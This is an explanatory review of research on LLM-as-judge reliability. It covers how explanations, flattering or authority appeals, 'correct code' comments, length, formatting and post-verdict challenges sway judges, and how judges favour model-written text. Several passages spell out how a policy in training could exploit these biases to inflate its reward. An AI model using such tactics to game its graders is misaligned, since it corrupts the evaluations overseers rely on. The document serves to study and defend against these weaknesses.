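| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 → 67.7 | 9.5 → 10.7 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 → 27.1 | 9.5 → 8.3 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7 → 13.5 | 7.1 → 4.8 | −0.19 | +0.03 |
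| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 → 38.5 | 22.6 → 16.7 | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3 → 28.4 | 22.6 → 12.0 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 → 10.4 | 19.0 → 4.8 | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7 → 27.1 | 60.7 → 23.8 | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 → 17.7 | 20.7 → 4.8 | −0.77 | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 → 26.0 | 27.4 → 9.5 | −0.60 | +0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4 → 38.5 | 46.3 → 35.7 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
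| Gemma 3 12B | 46.9 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 10.7 | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6 → 30.2 | 33.3 → 17.9 | −0.39 | +0.21 |

The eight open models, from InternVL3.5-14B down, lost about 20 points of CRR on average under each kind of explanation. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13. GPT-5.4 mini's loss of only about four points can be misleading, because it was already accepting 82% of wrong answers and its CRR had little room to fall. It had also written those wrong answers itself.

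Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations were attached. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter by the same amount whether the explanation was real or empty, so the explanation's content made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it improved almost as much with empty text. On a second dataset, where judges had to identify objects in everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's CRR from 75.0% to 70.8% and its IRR from 14.2% to 7.5%. They still made it slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's CRR hardly changed, from 92.5% to 90.8%, while the open models' CRR again fell by about 20 points.

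The 70 easy questions show how much knowing the answer protects a judge from persuasion. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on average when working alone. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one, and eleven of the fourteen judges did worse with the explanation. So knowing the answer roughly halves the effect of a persuasive explanation but doesn't remove it. Because this part of the test includes only wrong answers, it cannot show whether the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more lenient.

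JUPE probably understates the problem because it normally gives the judge the answer and the explanation separately, whereas a policy in training usually writes them as one text. When the researchers merged the two for six open judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 in the usual format. But JUPE may overstate the problem for current systems, because the researchers ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings and tested no Claude model and nothing from the GPT-6 series.

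### Warning the judge, or asking it to solve first

An obvious defence is to tell the judge to be careful. Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten of the judges, always with persuasive explanations attached.

| Addition to the prompt | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no addition | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Persuasive explanation, no addition | 24.4% | 11.3% |
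| "Be conservative" in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The two warnings and the request for a summary made almost no difference. The instruction to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 lost points of CRR, but about three-quarters of that gain came from two judges, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, whose CRR rose above its level without explanations. InternVL3.5-8B got slightly worse. By the formulas above, applied to these averages, the instruction moved the criterion about a third of the way back and left *d′* nearly unchanged, as one would expect from a request for strictness. The judges also rejected more right answers.

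The result for solving first is weak evidence against having judges do so, because the prompt limited the judge's output to the letter of its verdict. With reasoning turned down or off, a judge had little room to work out an answer before giving its verdict. A fairer test would make the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the policy's.

Changing the question a judge answers may help more than urging caution. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three newer judges rate explanations that models gave for denying requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave workable advice from those that did not, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly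 the facts the explanation named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma 4 31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8 27B only 0.67. The material is specialised, but the results suggest that a concrete question about consequences can improve a judge's skill, which JUPE's caution prompts did not do.

### Openness to a good argument

An explanation can justify changing a verdict, for example by pointing to a line on the chart that the judge overlooked or by containing a mistake that shows the answer is wrong. A judge that uses explanations well should accept more right answers and reject at least as many wrong ones, which raises its *d′*. Harmful persuadability shows up as a lower *c* with no gain in *d′*. With plain explanations, four of the eight open judges fit that pattern. In the other four, *d′* rose somewhat, but they also caught fewer wrong answers.

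Reading an explanation can also make a judge too strict. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges on text alone. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted many wrong answers to factual questions that it had rejected before seeing the reasoning behind them. On school mathematics problems, a stronger judge wrongly changed its verdict to a rejection on 14% of the samples.

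All of this needs an answer key. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* proposes a measure for questions that have none. Its material is fifteen appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in each of which at least one judge on the court dissented. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. In each trial, a judge model received the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The sides were assigned at random, so a judge that decided purely on the cases would favour each advocate half the time. The study defines persuadability between two advocates as

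*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. It is 0 if the choice of advocate makes no difference and 0.5 if the same one always wins.

Across twenty judge set-ups, the average score over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of cases before the firmest judge and in over 90% before the most persuadable. The researchers ran two further tests and found that a low score had two different causes. In one test, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they showed the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached unaided.

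| Judge | Average persuadability | Verdict changed by swapping the order | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% |

The first four judges have almost the same persuadability score, but for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 mostly kept to their own judgments. GPT-5 nano and Magistral Small accepted nearly any single argument, and scored low only because they could not tell which of two competing arguments was better. An operator who chose a judge by the first column alone might therefore pick one that decides almost at random. The one-sided test is closer to how a judge scores a policy's answers one at a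 time.

How the argument is presented can also affect the judge's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it read the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 showed the reverse pattern. A training set-up that lets the policy answer the judge's objections needs its own test, since results from single verdicts may not apply to it.

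Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether the judges were following better arguments or just better writing. When two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, the copy that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal substance had some influence. But the advantage was small, and it was statistically significant in only one match-up. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments agreed with the judge models that GPT-5.1 was the best, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, which makes their rankings an unreliable standard for good argument.

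## Checking for length, authority cues and appeals to the judge

An explanation gives a judge a reason, good or bad, to accept an answer. A policy can also add text that gives no reason, such as a compliment, an expert's endorsement or three paragraphs of padding. The paired test covers these additions too.

### Appeals inside the answer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran this test on mathematics, where tone should not matter. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini, scored each solution from 0 to 5. The researchers then inserted one of seven kinds of appeal into the solutions, and the judges scored them again.

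The main results cover four of the judges: the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Across six benchmarks, this gives 24 cases for each appeal. The last column below averages all six of GPT-4o's results, including the decreases.

| Appeal | What the added text claims | Cases in which the score rose (of 24) | Average rise in those cases | GPT-4o, average change |
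|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer worked hard and trusts the judge to reward it | 23 | 2.34% | +1.6% |
| Consistency | The judge has approved this kind of reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +1.7% |
| Identity | A judge that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% | 0.0% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | The judge is skilled enough to see the merit | 16 | 1.21% | −1.1% |
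| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −4.5% |
| Pity | The writer struggled in hard circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.8% |

Most gains are a few per cent, and 3% of a typical score here is about a tenth of a point. The largest gain was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on a set of competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The fourth column leaves out the cases in which the score fell, so it overstates the average effect of an appeal. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of 42 cases, and they fell on every benchmark when the solution claimed majority support. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but for GPT-4o the evidence comes mainly from two of the seven appeals.

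Every solution in the test was wrong, so the results cannot show whether an appeal raises the scores of correct solutions as much. If it does, the judge has become more lenient but no worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The baseline was also the bare solution, without a neutral sentence of similar length added, so some of the change may come from the longer text.

Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version did. The consistency appeal raised scores by 4.0% on average with the larger Qwen model and 2.4% with the smaller one, although appeals to pity and majority opinion raised the smaller model's scores and lowered the larger one's. The paper contradicts itself about GPT-4o, describing it as both the most robust judge and more susceptible than GPT-4o mini.

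Hwang and colleagues ran their follow-up tests only on the 14B Qwen model. Combining appeals to consistency and identity raised the scores it gave by 7.8% on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.4% for consistency alone and 1.5% for identity alone.

Comparing two solutions did not cancel the effect, which is expected because only one of them carried the appeal. On 100 questions, the consistency appeal raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins. The six-point change is small, and with only 100 questions, chance may account for some of it.

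Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency and pity, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason first tended to strengthen the appeals' effect, because the judge worked the appeal into its justification. The warnings in JUPE had a similarly weak effect.

### Why a few per cent matters in training

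An appeal to the judge that adds a tenth of a point would hardly matter in a single grade, but it matters in training because it recurs. Suppose the judge's scores for wrong solutions have a standard deviation of one point. If we average *n* solutions with the appeal and *n* without it, the expected difference is 0.1 with a standard error of √(2/*n*). The difference reaches twice the standard error at *n* = 800, and a training run scores far more answers than that. On problems the policy cannot solve, an appeal may be the easiest way to a higher score, if some of the policy's answers happen to contain one.

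An operator should also look at the most effective appeal instead of the average, because training would favor the appeals that raise scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, training would discourage claims of popularity, which lower scores, and reinforce reminders of the judge's past verdicts, which raise them. Averaged over all seven appeals, GPT-4o's scores fell by about 0.7%, which could be mistaken for resistance.

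### Authority cues

Authority cues are references, credentials or claims of expert approval that signal quality without adding any. Results on their effect conflict, even within Hwang and colleagues' study. Claiming that an expert had validated the solution raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by 4.6% on average and the two Qwen models' scores by about 1%, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1%.

Earlier work had already found differences between judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, inserted fake citations into one of two answers and counted how often the judge kept its verdict. GPT-4o kept it 78.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 84.6%. When asked the same question twice without any change, GPT-4o repeated its verdict 92.5% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 85.6%. So the citations account for roughly 14 percentage points of GPT-4o's changed verdicts and about one point of GPT-4 Turbo's.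 Fake books and quotations changed verdicts more often than fake web addresses did. The measure counts changes in both directions, so it does not show how often a citation helped the answer containing it.

The clearest effects come from labels that the evaluator attaches. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, labelled as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. Both judges favoured experts over other humans, humans over models, and models over unknown sources. They also favoured texts dated 2025 over texts dated 1950. The effect was stronger for GPT-4o and for creative writing, where quality is harder to establish. The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the labels and cited the content instead, so reading them would not have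 exposed the problem.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, put the cue inside the answer. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one right and one wrong human-written program per problem, and removed all comments from the programs. They then added a comment and asked eight judges, none newer than early 2025, whether the program was correct. Because the test includes right and wrong programs, we can apply the formulas for the decision criterion *c* and discriminability *d′* to it. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

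| Comment added | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | *c* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | −0.34 | 1.36 |
| "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | −0.70 | 1.44 |
| An expert wrote this | 84.6% | 60.8% | −0.37 | 1.29 |
| A beginner wrote this | 79.6% | 71.0% | −0.14 | 1.38 |

Simply claiming that the code was correct had a much larger effect than claiming that an expert wrote it. The claim of correctness shifted the criterion by about as much as JUPE's explanations did on average and left discriminability almost unchanged. In C++, Java and JavaScript, the "correct code" comment also cut GPT-4o's rejections of wrong programs by 9 to 12 points, while the expert comment cut them by 1 to 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted to the expert comment in no consistent direction. The beginner comment made both judges stricter on both right and wrong programs. A policy would therefore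 score higher by calling its work correct and never admitting inexperience.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50 good answers from 1 to 10 and then scored altered versions. Almost every alteration lowered the score. When GPT-4o was the judge, adding an irrelevant or incorrect authoritative reference cut the average from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as a factual error did.

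That is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. A wrong reference is a defect, so a careful judge should mark an answer down for it, and the test reveals little about how a judge treats references it finds plausible. The unaltered answers had also scored between 9 and 10, so a cue could hardly raise their scores, whereas Hwang and colleagues used wrong answers, whose scores could rise much further. Gao and colleagues also describe keeping an altered answer only if GPT-4o still gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94 from the same model.

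Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies tested, including where the cue appeared. A label in the evaluator's own prompt carries the evaluator's authority, so the judge has little reason to doubt it, while a comment in a program comes from whoever wrote the program. The two migration judges described earlier fit this pattern, since the false "expert" note that misled one of them came from a supposed pre-screening step, not from the work itself. In training, the operator writes the prompt and can leave out source labels and dates, but the policy can still write a credential into its answer.

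The relevance of the cue also matters, because a judge can see when a citation is on the wrong topic, whereas an expert's name beside a wrong solution does not contradict anything the judge can see. Feedback training would presumably favour citations that fit the answer, because a judge would not mark them down. A useful test therefore needs plausible invented references as well as irrelevant ones, attached to both right and wrong answers.

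The remaining difference is the judge. GPT-4o marked down some expert endorsements in mathematics and changed its verdicts in response to fake citations in 2024, and it also favoured texts labelled as written by an expert. How a judge treats one cue is a poor guide to how it will treat another.

### Length

Model judges in 2024 had a reputation for preferring long answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of one highly rated small model in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the model's score by 63%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. Some of the larger drop was probably deserved, since extreme compression can remove useful content, but the judge still penalized brevity far more than error. In a panel of four judges, overall scores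 followed style scores almost perfectly and had little relation to conciseness scores.

When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers without improving them, some judges preferred the longer versions and others disliked them.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), the largest recent audit, reports that length bias has nearly vanished. The researchers tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.011, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers contrast this with a variance of 20 to 40% in the 2023 literature.

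*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of debiasing methods published in April, measured length bias differently. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. All five judges also appear in the audit by Norman and colleagues, but the two sets of results are very different.

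| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Lean towards the longer answer (Soumik) | Lean towards formatted text (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The designs explain at least part of the difference. Two answers from MT-Bench differ in accuracy, completeness, style and length, and the other differences can hide a length preference that appears clearly when the content is the same. Soumik's test is also closer to what happens in training, where a policy can pad an answer whose content it cannot improve. His result is more useful for an operator, but he tested only 50 pairs and no model released in 2026.

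Other evidence suggests that the correlations with length are lower than they should be. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple predictors using only an answer's surface form reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human vote in 79 to 85% of the pairs that had a clear winner. If length is one of the surface features that predict the votes, judges that agree with the votes this often should show some correlation with length. Chen and colleagues argue instead that both findings stand, because the length bias is in the labels of some benchmarks and not in the judges.

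Formatting swayed Soumik's judges more than length did. The last column gives their preference for text with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version in 73 to 97% of a 30-pair subset, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

Some judges may now prefer brevity. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, meaning it chose the shorter answer in six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one, so the preference could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4 was not simply rewarding short answers. Gao and colleagues found that padding lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78, and that most of their judges also marked longer answers down slightly. They attribute this to a scoring guide that stressed correctness and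 relevance. In JUPE, explanations that added length but no content also made the judges slightly stricter.

An operator can accidentally choose a judge that prefers short answers. RewardBench, a common test for judges, includes a length control that keeps the right answer no longer than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that this control reversed the length bias instead of removing it. The shorter answer is the right one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would beat chance.

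Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims in ways that either preserved or changed the correct verdict, as decided by human annotators. At a matched level of stability, seven judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that preserved the correct one, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were worse at noticing that a claim had become more certain, for example because a hedge or condition had been removed, than at noticing that it covered more cases. The gap was 12 points, and all seven judges showed it. A policy that learns to write briefly could therefore delete caveats and make its answers more confident, and these judges would often miss the change. A low score for length bias does not rule this out, since a judge that rarely changes its verdict will also ignore padding.

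Soumik mainly compared remedies, testing nine methods. The best one has the judge reason and score against a list of criteria, runs each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. These gains do not show that the judges are resistant to length or formatting, because surface form predicts many of the human votes.

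### Pressure after the verdict

A model judge can change its verdict when someone argues against it. In a June study, *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compare 100 pairs of answers, then tested whether their verdicts held. Repeating the same prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for the answer the judge had rejected, using messages that only expressed doubt, offered reasons, or reported that outside experts disagreed. These challenges overturned 49% of verdicts overall, and the appeal to experts overturned 74%.

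Under the appeal to experts, the judges' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. Of the reversals for which human labels existed, 64% moved away from the human preference. The judges always reported a confidence of at least 70 out of 100, so an operator could not have used confidence to identify the verdicts most likely to be overturned. Verdicts on which the two judges initially disagreed were overturned most often, at a rate of 75%.

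In a second version of the test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the answer being argued for no more often than after a neutral request (49.4% against 51.3%). Since neutral requests changed no verdicts, this implies that about 9% of verdicts moved towards that answer and about 11% moved away from it. A challenge that agreed with the judge changed its verdict about as often as one that disagreed, which suggests that the judges were reacting more to being questioned than to the argument.

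In the second version, challenges that opposed the verdict overturned only about 18% of verdicts, compared with 49% in the first. The choice of target cannot explain that gap, so the wording of the challenges may account for part of the higher figure. Still, the first version is the one that resembles training with a right of appeal, because a policy would learn to challenge only the verdicts that went against it. If it were rewarded for each overturned verdict, it could gain even from challenges that changed the judge's verdicts at random.

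Most training set-ups give the policy no such right, and Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, offer a reason to keep it that way. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's reasoning. The model either received the reasoning as a user's reply to its own answer or saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate. On average, the eight models tested adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% as judges. Models that had been right abandoned their answer 45% of the time in conversation and 31% as judges.

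Judges were also slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones. They gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by a gap of 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 in conversation. Confident phrasing was especially effective in conversation. Telling the model what the answer should be, without giving reasons, succeeded 84.5% of the time, and the gap fell to 17.1 points.

An operator who wants to allow appeals could therefore give the original answer and the objection to a fresh judge as two positions to compare, without presenting either as a reply to the judge. That would have helped with seven of the eight models. The exception, GPT-4o mini, adopted the opposing answer more often as a judge (46.1%) than in conversation (37.6%). GPT-5.1 was the exception in the study of appeal cases.

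## Checking whether the judge favours model-written text

Apart from any padding, credentials or appeals a policy adds to an answer, a judge may prefer the way language models write in general, and a policy writes that way before feedback training starts. Human raters are less likely to share this preference, so replacing them could introduce a new bias while removing an old one. The risk is greatest when policy and judge come from the same family, meaning related models from one developer, because the policy may already write in the way the judge prefers. In the 2024 comparison of AI and human feedback, for example, a large PaLM 2 judge labelled the answers of small PaLM 2 policies.

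If the judge favours model-written text, training would favour answers that read more like typical model prose. A preference that applied equally to every answer would do little harm in training. It would cancel when the judge compares two answers. Under direct scoring, the learning algorithm reinforces answers that score above the policy's average, and an equal shift would move that average by the same amount. The bias also distorts comparisons between a policy and a human writer, or between policies from different model families, including those a developer runs to decide whether replacing the human raters worked.

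### Three preferences and how to test for them

A judge may favour its own text (self-preference), text from models in its family, or model-written text in general. If it rates its own answers highly, the cause could be any of these preferences, or the answers could actually be better. Each preference therefore needs a separate comparison, with a baseline that accounts for quality.

| The judge favours | What to compare | Baseline for quality |
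|---|---|---|
| Its own text | Its verdicts on its own answers and on other models' answers | Other judges' verdicts on the same answers |
| Its family's text | Its verdicts on related models' answers and on unrelated models' answers, leaving out its own | Verdicts on the same answers by judges from other families |
| Model-written text | Its verdicts on model-written and human-written texts with the same content | Human raters, or an answer key |

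A grid in which several models each write a text for every item, and every model then judges every text, covers the first two rows of the table. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, models the share of cases in which judge *j* chooses writer *i*'s text over a human's as

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the appeal of writer *i*'s text to all the judges, and *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general leaning towards model text. γ applies only when a judge reads its own text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is what remains. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the cells where a model judges its own text minus the average of all the other cells.

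Other model judges can serve as a baseline for measuring a judge's preference for its own text, but not for measuring a general preference for model-written text. If all the judges share that general preference, it raises *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ just as real quality would, so the grid cannot separate the two without human ratings or known answers.

### Does a judge favour its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) provided early evidence on this question in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested three models of that period on news summaries and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. This raised the worry that a judge might reward a copy of itself because it recognised the copy.

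In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (January 2026) asked whether such tests measure self-preference at all. A judge often compares answers to a question that it got wrong itself. It may then vote almost at random, giving about half of its votes to its own wrong answer. The researchers therefore took cases in which the judge's answer was the worse of the two, replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, and had the judge vote again. A judge that favours itself should give its own losing answer more support than it gives the substitute.

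They re-ran four earlier studies this way, with sixteen models and nine datasets. In the summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries 47 to 50% of the vote, but they gave the substitutes 18 to 23 points more, so the apparent strong self-preference reversed. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so those labels may reflect its own preferences.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. That figure matches a plain average of the percentage reductions outside the summary tests. Some reductions exceed 100% because the preference reversed, and these raise the average, so judges that do favour themselves may keep well over a tenth of their original score. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong answers 19 points more support than the substitute answers, and the gap for Llama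 3.3 70B was 23 points. These two figures come from 50 and 58 questions. Results were similar when the substitute had to make the same mistake as the judge, so a judge's agreement with its own beliefs does not fully explain the remaining preference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had already used a panel of three other models as the baseline. Their score is the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers minus the share the panel awards to them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, gave itself 52.3% of wins against Llama 3.1 70B. That was more than Llama gave it (50.0%) but less than the panel did (54.5%), so by this measure Qwen did not favour its own answers.

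Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges favour themselves less, because the self-preference score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 2.1 for the 14-billion one. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran this set-up, their results suggested the opposite. The smallest Qwen model supported its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but it supported the substitutes at almost exactly the same rate, so it was evidently guessing. The 32-billion-parameter version supported its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 points more than it supported the substitutes. A judge that guesses gives a weak model about half the wins when a competent panel gives it almost none, and the 2025 score counts the difference as self-preference.

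In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to compare only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by twenty other models to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The bias score is how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

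Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers by 31 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models' answers by 23 points. But the baseline measures only how consistently a judge chooses between other models' answers, not whether other judges would also have rejected Claude's. If they would have, part of the gap reflects the text rather than the judge. Żatuchin's term *a*ᵢ removes that effect, unlike Yang and colleagues' subtraction of the baseline.

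The size and direction of self-preference bias depend on the judge, so a single figure for all model judges would be misleading. An operator has to test the judge in use.

### A shared taste for model-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared model choices with human ones. The study used descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a rival text for each item. The same models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, seeing each pair of human and model texts in both orders.

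Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written which text. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Material | Writer of the model text | Humans chose the model text | Models chose the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
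| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Models favoured model-written text more than people did in five of the six comparisons, and by a very wide margin on products. The researchers count only the difference between the models' and people's preferences as bias, since people's preferences should also reflect any real advantage in the writing.

The human comparison used only 13 raters, with six for each kind of material, so one or two raters' tastes can shift an average. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. The materials also differ in how well they isolate style. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so the content was similar. For films, they received only a title and a year, so their summaries could differ in substance as well as style. The researchers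 describe limiting the length of the model's text only for abstracts, which would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones. Length may therefore explain some of the preference for model-written text in the other materials.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that some human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished, and that the models may respond to surface style without detecting authorship. Yu asked for expert-written texts and more diverse human evaluators. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over abstracts. They agreed that the human groups should be larger and more varied and that the models may be reacting to style, but said that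 treating a style of prose as evidence about the product is still an error.

Whether the judge can tell who wrote a text matters less for feedback training than for discrimination against human writers, because a policy can earn reward from a style either way. The size of the human gap matters more, and six raters are too few to determine it.

In October 2026, Żatuchin used the same data to test whether each model chose its own text more often than the other models did. He rebuilt the three grids from 21,828 valid choices. On products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5%. They chose their own text slightly less often than other models' text on abstracts, and 5.4 percentage points more often on films. The combined estimate of this self-preference, γ, is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

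The 1.9-point premium that judges gave their own text could have arisen by chance: of the 120 possible ways to decide which judge counts as "self" for each writer, 17 produced a premium at least as large. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but could easily miss one below 3 or 4. Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, against 36% for people, a gap of 41 to 59 points. The five judges' shared preference for GPT-4's descriptions is therefore more than ten times as large as any preference for their own writing.

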